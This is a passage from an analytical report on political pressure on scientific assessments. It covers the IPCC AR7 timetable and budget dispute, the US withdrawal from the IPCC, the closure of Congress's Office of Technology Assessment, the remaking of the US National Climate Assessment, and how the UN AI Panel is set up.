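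Governments resumed the session online from 1 to 3 December. They put off the decision on the timetable until their next in-person meeting and, early on 4 December, agreed a partial budget for 2027. Basu (2026) explains in *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* that this budget allows work to continue on all the planned reports. Skea publicly welcomed the "constructive tone" of the talks, but Carbon Brief quotes him calling the result a "severe compromise". Governments have yet to agree a budget for the rest of the cycle, so the same argument could return in 2027.

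### The case for more time

India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia have been the most vocal supporters of a slower timetable, and China, South Africa and Algeria have also objected to the faster one. They say small governments cannot properly review several long drafts at once while preparing for UN climate talks. Researchers in poorer countries also find it harder to publish in journals, so a later cut-off date would let the IPCC assess more of their work. Patricia Nying'uro, Kenya's IPCC representative, said the proposed schedule did not give developing countries enough time to "conduct research, publish their findings and have meaningful input".

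The IPCC selected the authors only in August 2025, so the 2028 schedules give them less than three years before the first volume is due. Based on the dates in Carbon Brief's comparison of past cycles, option 1 would deliver the last of the three volumes five years and two months after the cycle began, compared with six years for the fifth assessment and six and a half for the sixth. Option 3 would take six years, so it would not be unusually slow.

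These governments also object in principle to tying science to a negotiation. India called the stocktake "extraneous" to the IPCC, and Saudi Arabia said the IPCC "serves a broader mandate" than informing it. They are right that no rule requires the IPCC's work to coincide with the stocktake. When the 2023 stocktake ended, countries only invited the IPCC to consider how best to align its work with later ones. According to Bomzan, Skea acknowledged in his own paper that governments had never agreed on this. They had discussed the mismatch between the two cycles as early as 2017, when the options included five-year assessments and special reports timed for each stocktake. The group they set up to study the problem deadlocked.

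### The case for 2028

Small island states, European countries and many of the least developed countries want all three volumes in time for the stocktake. Vanuatu said delay would deprive countries of important scientific information before major international meetings. The Netherlands said publishing afterwards would "significantly lower the policy relevance" of the assessment. France complained of attempts to "arbitrarily slow down and postpone" the reports.

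The IPCC's governing principles give this side some support. They direct the panel to concentrate partly on "actions in support of" the UN climate convention's work, and to coordinate its sessions with related international meetings "to the extent possible". This wording doesn't set a deadline, but it does make the stocktake hard to dismiss as irrelevant.

Supporters also deny that the schedule is rushed. Saint Kitts and Nevis pointed out that AR7 includes fewer special reports than the previous cycle, and Luxembourg noted that the pandemic had delayed that cycle. The fourth assessment took almost exactly as long to produce its three volumes as option 1 would allow. The co-chairs said they had made some reviews overlap so that experts could compare the drafts.

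Both sides say they are defending inclusion. A later cut-off date would help some researchers in developing countries get their work into the assessment, while publication in 2028 would help vulnerable countries use it in negotiations. The co-chairs' longer review periods partly addressed the first concern but did not persuade the objectors.

### Evidence about motive

Saudi Arabia denies that it wants to delay the science. In a statement at COP31, reproduced in Al-Monitor's *Saudi Arabia defends stance on climate reports amid COP31 fight* (2026), its delegation said it wanted to protect the "scientific integrity, independence and inclusivity" of the reports, but did not say when they should appear. A month earlier, however, Saudi delegates in Addis Ababa had asked for two of the three volumes to come out in 2029.

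Three unnamed delegates told Climate Home that China and some other high-income developing countries seemed keen to keep the reports out of the stocktake, for fear of pressure to cut emissions. The delegates were describing other governments' intentions, so their account is suggestive at best. Greenpeace's Yao Zhe sees a similar group of countries slowing talks on emission cuts at the UN climate negotiations. Saudi Arabia and Russia refused to "welcome" the IPCC's 1.5°C report in 2018, which makes it more plausible that they would prefer the next stocktake to go ahead without new findings on emissions.

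Lindsey Fielder-Cook, who observed the Lima talks for the Quaker UN Office, thought the blocking governments had "serious and genuine concerns", including about equity in climate modelling. But they also complained about having too few staff and about reviews that fell in holiday periods. Small island states and many of the least developed countries, which have even fewer staff, did not raise these problems. Fielder-Cook suspected such complaints were cover for reasons the governments would not state publicly.

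Kenya and Zimbabwe are exceptions to this pattern. They do not have large climate bureaucracies either, yet both opposed the faster schedule. The objectors probably have different motives, and a single government may have more than one. Kari de Pryck, a Geneva researcher who studies the IPCC, told Carbon Brief that "clearly, there is obstruction", but that some of the comments on inclusivity were legitimate. A late report would affect the stocktake in the same way whatever the motive.

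### Whether governments could have voted

The majority could probably have sought a vote on the timetable under Principle 10, which lets governments vote on procedural issues when they cannot reach consensus. Antigua and Barbuda argued in Lima that the timetable was normally a procedural matter that governments did not negotiate. Opponents could have disputed both that the matter was procedural and that consensus was impossible.

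The budget is more difficult because the IPCC's financial procedures (2018) require governments to adopt it by consensus before the financial year begins, in a clause that offers no alternative. The 1996 version had the same requirement. This specific rule suggests that Principle 10 does not cover the budget, though someone might argue that it does. A government that lost a vote on the timetable could therefore refuse to approve the money for the meetings needed to keep to it, and could also delay the summaries during line-by-line approval. Either tactic could prevent the majority from getting its reports in 2028.

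Delay is also easier to defend than a change to the text. A government that asks for more time does not have to dispute any finding, and it can say that more time will improve the science.

Consensus usually protects the existing arrangement, because nothing changes until everyone agrees. But delay does change the timetable, because the earliest publication dates become unachievable while governments argue. Skea had said the reports could appear in time for the stocktake only if governments decided by the end of 2026. When governments postponed the decision in December, they made publication in 2029 more likely for at least some volumes, although most of those that took a side in Lima had wanted 2028.

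## Withdrawing people, money and membership: the United States in 2025 and 2026

The United States stopped attending IPCC meetings, whereas the governments that held up the timetable had to attend them to do so. From February 2025 the Trump administration withheld its delegates, support staff, nominations and money from the IPCC, and in January 2026 it announced that the country was leaving. Universities, charities and other governments have replaced part of what the IPCC lost, but none of them can fill the US government's seat in the Plenary.

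### The first Trump administration

During Trump's first term the United States continued to take part in the IPCC but stopped paying into its trust fund in 2017, and other governments paid more. According to a budget paper from the IPCC (2025), France gave 5.5 million Swiss francs in 2018, up from about 175,000 the year before, and the European Union more than doubled its contribution, to 620,000. The United States later resumed its payments.

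American diplomats kept a lower profile at climate meetings in those years. One longtime IPCC contributor, quoted in Scientific American's *Trump Orders U.S. Scientists to Skip Key Climate Meeting*, called them "helpful and constructive". The State Department continued to nominate authors and support their travel, as it had under every earlier president.

### From the Hangzhou meeting to the memorandum

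On 4 February 2025, two weeks into his second term, Trump ordered a review of US membership of all international organisations. The first cuts at the IPCC came ten days later, long before the State Department reported its findings.

The US cuts affected the IPCC working group on reducing emissions, whose technical support unit worked under a NASA contract. The Washington Post reported that the unit's ten staff could not do any IPCC work from 14 February. NASA then ended the contract, and a spokesperson told Nature that the agency was following guidance to eliminate "non-essential consulting contracts". According to Science, NASA's leaders made the decision, rather than the federal programme that normally runs US contributions to the IPCC.

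On 20 February, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that State Department officials could not travel to the IPCC session in Hangzhou, where governments were about to agree the outlines of AR7. Katherine Calvin, NASA's chief scientist and one of the two co-chairs of an IPCC working group, did not go either. The United States had attended every previous session since 1988.

It is less clear how far the ban extended. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Creates Uncertainty for World's Crucial Climate Report* (2025) cites media reports of a stop-work order for government scientists taking part in IPCC assessments. But Gavin Schmidt, the director of NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, wrote that week that there was "no blanket prohibition" on US scientists serving with the IPCC.

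In March the administration dismissed Calvin from NASA, which abolished the post of chief scientist. She remained a co-chair, because governments elect the co-chairs and a national employer cannot remove them. Inside Climate News' *Despite Lack of Federal Support, US Scientists Continue Work* quotes IPCC chair Jim Skea as saying he saw "no route to her leaving that role".

The US government also nominated no authors for AR7 before the April deadline and stopped supporting authors' travel. It paid nothing into the IPCC trust fund in 2025, although the Biden administration had pledged about $1.5 million for the year. In October it missed a second session, in Lima. On 7 January 2026 Trump signed a memorandum withdrawing the United States from 66 international organisations, including the IPCC.

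### Leaving a body with no membership treaty

The memorandum, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), directs federal agencies to carry out the withdrawals "as soon as possible". It divides the 66 organisations into 31 UN bodies, including the UN climate convention, and 35 non-UN bodies. For the UN bodies, it defines withdrawal as ending participation or funding "to the extent permitted by law". It does not define withdrawal for the non-UN group, in which it lists the biodiversity panel IPBES and the IPCC, although the IPCC calls itself a UN body.

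The classification makes little practical difference, because the IPCC has no procedure for leaving. The IPCC replied the next day that participation was "voluntary, free and open to all WMO and UN Member countries". The United States can therefore take part whenever it wants, as long as it belongs to the UN or the WMO. Neither the WMO nor UNEP, the IPCC's parent bodies, is on Trump's list. Carbon Brief's *What Trump's US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean* (2026) points out that a country that doesn't want to take part can stay away, as the US government had already been doing for almost a year.

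Leaving the UN climate convention is harder. A country must notify the UN secretary-general in writing and wait a year. The US Senate approved the treaty by 92 votes to 0 in 1992, and the Supreme Court has never settled whether a president acting alone can withdraw from such a treaty. Lawyers also disagree about whether a future president would need a new Senate vote to rejoin. The Yale law professor Oona Hathaway sees a "very strong case" that the original approval would be enough, but Michael Gerrard of Columbia University notes that nobody has tested this theory in court.

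A future president could reverse the IPCC withdrawal by sending a delegation to the next session. Resources' *America's Great Global Governance Withdrawal Risks Global Climate Action* also describes the first of the two exits as easy to reverse and the second as possibly lasting.

The same openness would let the current administration return for a single meeting to oppose a text. It did something similar in October 2025, when it joined UNEP's talks only at the end, to object. The memorandum directs US agencies to stay out of the IPCC, but no IPCC rule would keep them out if the president changed his mind.

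### The administration's reasons

The administration explained the 66 withdrawals together and published no separate case against the IPCC. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) says that many of the organisations promote "radical climate policies" and "global governance" at the expense of US sovereignty and economic strength, and that taxpayers had spent billions on them "with little return". Secretary of State Marco Rubio listed "climate orthodoxy" among the causes the organisations served, according to The Jerusalem Post. The American Society of International Law summarises his other complaints as redundancy, mismanagement and ineffectiveness.

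These reasons are hard to test against the IPCC's record, because the State Department's review did not appear to be public when Trump acted on it. The cost argument is weak for the IPCC. By Carbon Brief's count, the United States has contributed about $67 million since 1988, or less than $2 million a year.

The IPCC critic Roger Pielke opposed the decision for reasons the administration might have been expected to share. In *Leaving the IPCC and UNFCCC is Bad for the United States*, Pielke (2026) writes that the United States backed the IPCC's creation partly to restrain activist scientists. He thinks the physical science working group has mostly handled extreme weather fairly, but that climate advocates have captured the impacts working group. In his view, they are more likely to capture the rest of the IPCC without the United States, and other countries could then use its reports against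 American interests.

Pielke's argument depends on US delegates pressing for accuracy, which this administration's delegates might not have done. Trump calls climate change a hoax, and US officials had just helped block agreement on the summary of UNEP's report. Robert Kopp of Rutgers University, an IPCC author who sees the exit as a rejection of the evidence, told E&E News that the administration was not going to negotiate on climate anyway, "so maybe it doesn't matter much".

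### How many American authors the IPCC lost

Published counts of US authors range from 46 to more than 70 because they include different people. *IPCC's seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south* (Tandon, 2025) lists 55 authors at US institutions among the more than 660 writing AR7's three main volumes. Only the UK had more, with 59. The equivalent US figure for the sixth assessment was 74 out of 721, the most of any country.

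That looks like a fall of about a quarter, but the two figures may not be comparable. Tandon counted authors by the country where they work, while the source of the older figure, Carbon Brief's *The gender, nationality and institution of IPCC AR6 scientists*, describes its results in terms of nationality. The difference matters because 28 of the 59 authors working in the UK are citizens of other countries.

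Inside Climate News gives a lower figure of 46 American researchers, but also reports that the United States still has more authors than any other country. Both can be true if the 46 are US citizens, because many of the UK's authors are not British. If so, the closest comparison may be 74 to 46, a fall of more than a third. Inside Climate News also compares the 46 with 210 Americans in the fifth assessment, but does not explain which roles the older figure covers, so the apparent drop of almost 80 per cent is unreliable.

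Two higher counts come from the effort to recruit US authors. Harvey and Schonhardt (2026) report in *The IPCC said humans cause climate change* that the IPCC approved 63 US scientists. The American Geophysical Union's web page *USAA-IPCC Calls for Experts* puts the number of Americans serving the IPCC at more than 70.

| Count | Current cycle | Earlier cycle | Who is included |
|---|---|---|---|
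| Tandon | 55 | 74 (sixth assessment) | Authors at US institutions; the earlier figure is probably by nationality |
| Inside Climate News | 46 | 210 (fifth assessment) | "American researchers", probably US citizens; earlier roles unclear |
| Harvey and Schonhardt | 63 | None given | US scientists approved as authors |
| AGU | More than 70 | None given | US citizens and US-based experts, including review editors and committee members |

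The government's withdrawal explains only part of the decline. The IPCC has been trying to recruit more authors from poorer countries, and authors at institutions in the global south now make up a record 42 per cent. Pamela McElwee, a Rutgers professor who helped organise the US nominations, said she was not worried about having fewer Americans because it had "made space for other folks". By her reckoning, the total was as high as in the previous cycle.

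However, government scientists almost disappeared from the author teams. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which runs much of the country's climate research, had eight authors in the sixth assessment. It has one in AR7, who is listed as retiring at the end of April 2025. McElwee said the number of federal scientists willing to stand had "dropped precipitously" because they felt unable to take the role. The loss may matter more than the totals show, because universities can replace these authors with other climate scientists, but not always with ones who run national observing programmes.

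### The support unit and the trust fund

Losing the support unit was the most immediate practical problem, because its staff help produce a volume that ran to more than 2,000 pages last time. Delta Merner of the Union of Concerned Scientists, who observed the Hangzhou session, counted nine US personnel among the unit's ten staff. Merner (2025) adds in *Trump Blocked Federal Scientists from Attending Latest IPCC Meeting* that the stoppage sidelined a separate NOAA unit, which provided editing, graphics and computing.

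Skea told Carbon Brief that there was no "comparable circumstance" in the IPCC's history. By custom, the co-chair from a developed country brings support for the unit, and Calvin no longer could. But the working group already had a second office in Malaysia, the home of its other co-chair, Joy Jacqueline Pereira. The office had started with money from the United States, Norway and New Zealand.

The IPCC's 2025 budget paper added about 905,000 francs for the Malaysian office. The money came from contributions by Australia, New Zealand, Norway and Sweden, and from funds the United States had given in 2023 and 2024, so the US government helped pay to replace its own staff. The paper does not say how many people this money employed, so it is unclear how much of the lost capacity the office recovered.

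The money lost from the trust fund has been harder to replace. According to Carbon Brief, the United States had provided around 30 per cent of all voluntary contributions in the IPCC's history, more than four times as much as the next largest direct contributor, the EU. The United States gave about $1.8 million in 2024. Harvey and Schonhardt name Germany as the second-largest donor that year, with $383,000, but the IPCC's accounts show twice as much from France as from Germany.

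Stopping these payments made an existing shortage worse. The IPCC had already spent more than it received in 2024, when the United States was still paying. The EU's contribution fell from 3.1 million francs in 2023 to about 40,000 in 2024, although its payments have always varied widely from year to year. A US payment similar in size to the 2024 one would have covered roughly half of the 3.1 million franc shortfall in 2025.

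Other governments have not yet filled the gap as they did after 2017. The Pacific news agency PINA reported that an IPCC official told the UN climate meetings in Bonn in mid-2026 that only 19 per cent of the year's approved budget had arrived. In Inside Climate News' *Global Climate Panel Faces Strife, Potential Funding Crunch*, Skea acknowledged risks in the worst funding scenarios but said, "I don't have existential angst about it at the moment". The secretariat, however, has projected that the fund could be empty by the end of 2028.

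### The universities' alliance

Observer organisations can also nominate authors, so American universities could do so without the government. Ten universities, colleges and research institutes with observer status, including Princeton, Yale and Rutgers, formed the US Academic Alliance for the IPCC in March 2025. The American Geophysical Union (AGU), a scientific society, hosts it. Axios' *Universities team up to get U.S. scientists into IPCC* (2025) reported that the alliance formed soon after the State Department did not attend the Hangzhou meeting.

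The alliance's members opened a website on 20 March where researchers could put themselves forward, and closed it on 4 April so that they could submit the names before the IPCC's mid-April deadline, according to AGU's *New US Academic Alliance for the IPCC opens critical nomination access* (2025). They submitted more than 280 names, and the IPCC then made its selection from several thousand nominations worldwide.

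If all 63 of the approved US scientists were on the Alliance's list, more than a fifth of its candidates succeeded. Other organisations may also have nominated some of them, which the IPCC allows. The Alliance proposed at least as many people as the US government had for the special report on cities earlier in the same cycle, when the government nominated 250. In December 2025 the Alliance proposed another 33 experts for a report on methods of removing carbon dioxide. It also runs training sessions for people who want to review drafts.

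The other task was paying for travel, because the trust fund does not cover authors from rich countries. The Alliance and AGU raised money for Americans to attend author meetings, and several philanthropies contributed. Skea said that such support had allowed the cities report's US authors to attend in person. Before the money was certain, Kevin Gurney of Northern Arizona University told Inside Climate News (*Some US Scientists Stick with the IPCC*, 2025) that he would pay his own way if necessary.

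The arrangement has worked so far, but it depends on continued fundraising. The IPCC plans at least four author meetings for each working group, and donors who fund the first may not fund later ones. The government could also put pressure on university researchers in other ways. McElwee was mainly concerned that federal officials might tell the selected authors "what it is that they're allowed to do".

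A network of universities also cannot act as a member government. It can nominate people, observe sessions and encourage experts to comment on drafts, but it cannot submit the government's comments on a draft summary, vote for the next chair or take part in a consensus decision on the budget. It cannot order federal agencies to let their scientists participate either.

### The empty seat in approval sessions

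Skea played down the effect of the US absence in Hangzhou. He said that about 60 member countries are absent from each session and that "nobody within the meeting mentioned the US absence". The absence also did not cause the deadlock over the timetable, which had begun in 2024, when the United States was still attending.

The comparison with other absent countries is not entirely convincing, because the United States was one of the most active participants in the approval sessions for the sixth assessment. The sessions for AR7 are still to come, and if the United States stays away, its officials will have no say in the sentences that other governments read and quote. McElwee thinks this harms US interests. Kristie Ebi, a public health researcher who held a leading role in earlier reports, said that absence "binds our hands in terms of the influence on the direction of the report".

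The absence of US delegates could weaken or strengthen the IPCC's summaries. In Berlin in 2014, American delegates were among those who defended the figures on country groups that other governments wanted removed. Without the Americans, the next summaries could lose similar material more easily. But under the current administration, a US delegation might have joined the objectors, as it did over UNEP's report. Before the Hangzhou meeting, some climate advocates said it might be better if the Americans stayed home, especially if they were going to oppose publishing AR7 in time for the global stocktake. Merner considered past US participation valuable, but she also thought the Americans' absence might benefit the IPCC overall, given Trump's statements about climate science.

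Much therefore depends on who is president when governments approve the texts. Trump's term ends in January 2029. Under the two fastest timetables governments were considering in Addis Ababa, they would approve all three main volumes before then. Under the slowest, they would approve the volumes on impacts and on cutting emissions afterwards. The Synthesis Report is due in late 2029, so the next administration could send a delegation to approve it even if the United States had missed every earlier session.

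## Closing or replacing a national assessment

The United States could leave the IPCC but could not close it. National assessments are more vulnerable to political pressure because a single government pays for them and appoints the people who run them. That government can shut an assessment down or commission a rival report from authors it prefers. Congress closed its own Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, and the Trump administration has used both methods on climate science since 2025.

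### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 because members wanted scientific advice from outside the president's agencies. The office produced about 750 assessments and other studies, which set out policy options without recommending one. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, its board had six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, and a nonvoting director. The office's last full budget was about $22 million. The law capped its permanent staff at 143, though the American Institute of Physics's *On the Edge* (1995) reports 190 employees, a figure that probably includes contractors.

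In 1994 Republicans won the House of Representatives for the first time in 40 years, after promising to cut Congress's own staff and spending. They and other critics made three main complaints about OTA:

- Other agencies could do the same work. Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee on Congress's budget, called the duplication "serious" while praising OTA's professionals.
- It was slow. An assessment took 18 months on average, and some appeared after Congress had already decided.
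- It was biased. Republicans particularly resented its criticism of President Reagan's plan for a shield against ballistic missiles.

Graves and Schuman (2020), in *Science, Technology, and Democracy*, argue that symbolism mattered far more than any of these, because abolishing one of its own agencies would give Congress the moral authority to make deeper cuts elsewhere. Testimony from the conservative Heritage Foundation supports this reading. Its representative wanted to close OTA, yet told a hearing in April 1995 that it did "good work and useful work".

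Closing the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) saved little, since it cost less than one per cent of what Congress spent on itself. The Republican senator Chuck Grassley, a member of OTA's board, said its warnings about a single synthetic fuels programme had helped save $60 billion. Some Democrats supported closure, including Harry Reid, who called the office "a luxury". An attempt to move its work into the Congressional Research Service nearly succeeded. OTA mainly served committee chairs, so most members of Congress had little reason to fight for it. It closed on 29 September 1995, according to its own publication *The OTA Legacy*.

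Congress never repealed the law that created the Office of Technology Assessment, so Congress could reopen the office just by funding it. In 2019 the House voted $6 million to do so, but the final budget left the money out.

The effect of closing OTA is hard to measure because Congress also cut its other sources of expertise. Between 1994 and 2015, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending, lost 35 per cent of its staff, and the Congressional Research Service lost 27 per cent. In a 2023 report, the Brennan Center for Justice gives the example of a "virtual" border fence of sensors and cameras, on which Congress spent nearly $1 billion between 2005 and 2011. Congress apparently relied on assurances from the contractor, Boeing, and the fence never worked properly. OTA might have spotted the problem, but nobody can show that it would have. The Brennan Center also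 warns that Congress now depends too heavily on technology companies to understand AI.

GAO gradually took over part of OTA's role. It produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019, then set up a dedicated team. By August 2023 the team had 157 staff, more than OTA's cap on permanent staff. Measured by headcount, Congress took about a quarter of a century to replace OTA.

### Dismissing the climate assessment's authors

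The National Climate Assessment appears to have stronger protection because the law requires the report itself, not just an office. Since 1990, Congress has required the government to report every four years on how climate change affects the country. The US Global Change Research Program, which coordinates more than a dozen federal agencies, published the fifth edition in 2023.

The programme was vulnerable because its staffing depended on a five-year contract between NASA and the consulting firm ICF, which was due to run until spring 2026. The administration cancelled the contract in April 2025, and most of the programme's staff lost their jobs, according to Science News' *Losing a key U.S. climate report would hurt future disaster prep*. NASA had disabled the IPCC's support unit in the same way two months earlier.

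On 28 April officials emailed the roughly 400 volunteers writing the sixth assessment to release them from their roles. They wrote that the scope of the assessment was "currently being reevaluated" (WYSU, 2025). The White House did not answer questions about why it had dismissed the volunteers. Eos' *U.S. National Climate Assessment Likely Dead After Contract Canceled* (2025) reports that the email also mentioned possible "future opportunities to contribute or engage".

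That summer the administration took the published assessments offline. Climate.us, a site founded by former staff of the government's climate website, posted a copy of the fifth assessment (*Climate experts respond to the government's plan*, Climate.us, 2026). After the removal, its findings were harder to come across but still publicly available.

The American Geophysical Union and the American Meteorological Society offered to publish research that the dismissed authors had prepared, according to The Daily Climate's *Scientists move forward with climate assessment work despite federal dismissals*. The resulting U.S. Climate Collection consists of separate papers, which do not provide an overall judgement of the evidence, and federal agencies have no duty to consider them.

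### The Energy Department's report

In July 2025 the Energy Department published *A Critical Review of Impacts of Greenhouse Gas Emissions on the U.S. Climate*, which argued that mainstream science overstated the dangers of warming. Energy Secretary Chris Wright had picked its five authors, all well-known critics of mainstream climate science: John Christy, Judith Curry, Steven Koonin, Ross McKitrick and Roy Spencer. In its 2001 memo, ExxonMobil had proposed putting Christy and one other scientist in charge of US input to the IPCC.

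The Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration's climate skepticism effort violated federal law, judge rules* (2026) dates their selection to shortly after the dismissal of the assessment's authors. The report's preface puts it in late March, about a month before the dismissals. If the preface is right, the replacement was under way before the administration dismissed the original authors.

The five met in secret at least 18 times, according to *Trump DOE's Climate Skepticism Effort Violated Federal Law, Judge Rules*, a news digest from the Society of Environmental Journalists. They sent Wright a draft dated 27 May. The department released the final version on 29 July, the day the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to repeal its 2009 endangerment finding. The finding held that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, and it was the legal basis for federal limits on emissions.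 The proposal's scientific argument for repeal "relied heavily" on the May draft, according to *Regulatory Reset*, from the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

In their preface, the authors defended the report as a correction to assessments that had shut out dissent. They said they had focused on evidence that recent assessments played down or omitted, and that no official had controlled the text. McKitrick had some grounds for the complaint, since Phil Jones had talked in 2004 of keeping one of McKitrick's papers out of an IPCC report, though the IPCC eventually cited it. But a group made up entirely of dissenters was likely to be one-sided too.

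In early September, during the Energy Department's public comment period, more than 85 scientists submitted a point-by-point review of the report that ran to over 400 pages. Andrew Dessler of Texas A&M University and Robert Kopp of Rutgers coordinated it. The scientists found that the five authors had chosen data to suit their conclusions and had misrepresented studies they cited. Ben Santer, whom the energy industry's allies had attacked in 1996, said they had misrepresented his own research. Scientists inside the department had also criticised the report, according to E&E News' *Trump sidelines climate contrarians in science rollback*.

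The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine carried out a separate, self-funded review that September. They examined what researchers had learned since 2009 rather than trying to rebut the Energy Department line by line. E&E News' *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback* reports that their 135-page study found stronger evidence than in 2009 that emissions harm the public.

### The lawsuit and the repeal

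The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires groups that advise federal agencies to meet in public, open their records and include a fair balance of views. The Energy Department's group had done none of this. The Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists (2025) sued on 12 August, asking the court to stop the violations, make the group's work public and require the government to follow the law if it used outside advisers again.

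The government argued that the law did not apply, because the five had merely "assembled to exchange facts or information". Judge William Young, a Reagan appointee, rejected that argument in September. But he found no irreparable injury and refused a preliminary injunction, according to Mealey's *Mass. Federal Judge Rules 'Secret' Climate Change Resistance Group Subject To FACA* (2025).

The case continued after the Energy Department disbanded the group. E&E News' *Judge orders DOE to release records on climate working group* reports that the Justice Department eventually stopped contesting the claim and that Young gave the Energy Department two weeks to hand over the group's records. Those records made the authors' private messages public. On 30 January 2026 Young declared the violations "established as a matter of law", in a judgment quoted in Environmental Defense Fund's *Court Rules Trump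 Administration's Secret "Climate Working Group" Violated Federal Law* (2026).

Thirteen days later EPA repealed the endangerment finding anyway. The repeal ended all federal greenhouse gas standards for motor vehicles, according to *EPA Finalizes Repeal of Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding*, by the law firm Jones Day. EPA no longer relied on the Energy Department's report. It argued instead that the Clean Air Act does not allow it to regulate emissions because of global climate change, although the Supreme Court had ruled in 2007 that the agency had this authority. *Trump EPA Dropped Controversial DOE Report From Endangerment Finding Repeal* (Pillion, 2026) quotes the agency as saying that it therefore could not "resolve remaining scientific controversies".

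EPA said in a footnote that it had dropped the report "in light of concerns raised by some commenters". The final judgment probably came too late to be the main reason EPA dropped it, but by then the government had stopped defending the group's secrecy, and the scientists' criticisms had been public for five months. E&E News concluded that the administration was unwilling to risk a court fight over climate science. The National Academies' review did not change the outcome, because EPA said the repeal was a legal question outside the Academies' expertise.

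### The assessment under new management

After the lawsuit, the administration invited the same five authors in December 2025 to start work on the sixth National Climate Assessment, Eos reports. In July 2026, Waldman (2026) revealed in *The administration has a new climate change office* that the administration had rebuilt the office responsible for the assessment and put a critic of climate science in charge. The new director, Matthew Wielicki, is a former University of Alabama geochemist who has called climate change an "imaginary problem" on social media and asked his followers there what the sixth assessment should include.

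A White House spokesperson said the programme had served "political agendas instead of sound science" and would now fulfil its legal mandate. Sceptics welcomed the appointment. Watts Up With That?'s *Science Over Climate Narrative* (2026) argued that objective assessment, based on transparent data and reproducible analysis, could help restore public trust in scientists. The five authors met in secret in 2025, which fell short of that standard of transparency.

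On 25 August 2026 the administration proposed to amend the already published fifth assessment because it used very high emissions scenarios. These included RCP8.5, which Trump had misrepresented in May. The public had until 9 September to comment.

*Comment on proposed amendment to the Fifth National Climate Assessment* (Kopp, 2026) accepts that the high-emissions scenario RCP8.5 is not a likely future, citing projections that put the chance of exceeding RCP8.5's level of heating by 2100 at 0.5 per cent. But the fifth assessment never presented the scenario as likely, and labelled it "Very High". Under the same projections, the assessment's most optimistic scenario is even less probable.

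Kopp mainly objects that an unlikely scenario can still be useful. Climate models reach 3 or 4°C of warming sooner when they assume very high emissions, so these runs help scientists study the effects of such warming. The world could get that hot even with lower emissions. One estimate Kopp cites, based on current policies and technology, puts warming in 2100 between 2.0 and 3.9°C. Engineers also design flood defences for events they do not expect.

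His other objection is that new research on scenarios belongs in the sixth assessment, with full peer review, rather than in changes to a finished report. The IPCC's procedure for correcting errors also doesn't allow new research to be added to a finished report.

California joined a coalition of states opposing the change (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Trump Administration Interference on Climate Assessment, Supports Scientists*, 2026). Pacenza, Stoll and Chernila warn in *Trump Administration Moves to Amend National Climate Study* (2026) that the change would weaken the fifth assessment's role in federal policy and planning. That role could matter for years, because the sixth assessment was not due until late 2027 or 2028 even under the original plan.

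### Which protections worked

Statutes offered the least protection. OTA could not use its legal powers without a budget, and the 1990 law did not stop the administration from choosing new authors for the climate assessment. The law may even have made replacing the report more attractive than dropping it. Dropping it would break the law, but a sixth edition by sceptics would meet the requirement on paper and carry the same official title as the previous five.

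The open-meeting law achieved more, but slowly. It exposed how the Energy Department's group had worked and gave opponents a clear legal victory. By the time of the ruling, however, EPA had used the group's report in its proposal, and the ruling did not bar the group's members from further government work. A department that follows the law could still appoint sceptics, but it would have to include other views and open the meetings to the public.

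Independent scientists responded fastest. The volunteer reviewers and the National Academies both published within two months of the Energy Department's report, without needing the administration's permission or money. Their reviews and the lawsuit probably helped persuade EPA to abandon its scientific argument. The reviews could not save the endangerment finding, because EPA had a legal argument for repeal that did not depend on the science.

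## How the international AI assessments are built and the pressure they have met

The Trump administration could dismiss the US climate assessment's authors because a single government ran the assessment. The UN AI Panel answers to the whole General Assembly, while the UK provides much of the staff for the International AI Safety Report. Governments do not approve the reports of either assessment, so both have avoided the kind of bargaining that removed country figures from the IPCC's 2014 summary. But both still depend on governments and donors, and critics have so far focused on who sits on the UN AI Panel and who pays for it.

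### How the UN AI Panel works

The UN General Assembly set out the Panel's rules in *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), resolution 79/325, which it adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025. The resolution sets up a panel of 40 experts, who serve for three years in a personal capacity and review existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. They must produce one summary report a year, which should be relevant to policy without prescribing it, and can publish shorter "thematic briefs" when they think it necessary.

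Governments have most of their influence when the panel's members are chosen. The UN Secretary-General holds an open call for candidates and recommends 40 people, whom the General Assembly then appoints. He must give "due consideration" to people nominated by governments but can choose others. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve. Secretary-General António Guterres picked the current members from more than 2,600 candidates, according to the Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact*. The International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies reviewed the candidates first.

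The members elect their leaders, including two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. They chose Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021. Having two posts avoids the choice governments faced in 2002 between Robert Watson and an IPCC chair from a developing country. Governments have no vote in the Panel's election.

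Once the members are appointed, governments can comment on the Panel's work but not approve it. The co-chairs update the General Assembly up to twice a year and hear its views. They also present the annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly UN meeting for governments and other interested groups. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) states in its first report that it had "full discretion" over the content. Its members have the UN status of "experts on mission", which means they have promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source.

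Governments limited what the Panel may study, and they made the limit stricter as they negotiated. The second draft of the resolution, which the UN (2025) published in June, mentioned the "non-military domain" only when describing an earlier agreement. The third draft said that the resolution "focuses on" non-military AI, and the fourth, published in July, restricted the Panel's own activities to it. The final text kept that restriction. As a result, the Panel's first report leaves out military AI and the misuse of chemical and biological technologies where it concerns the military. A limit like this applies to every report, though it attracts less attention than a sentence deleted from a summary.

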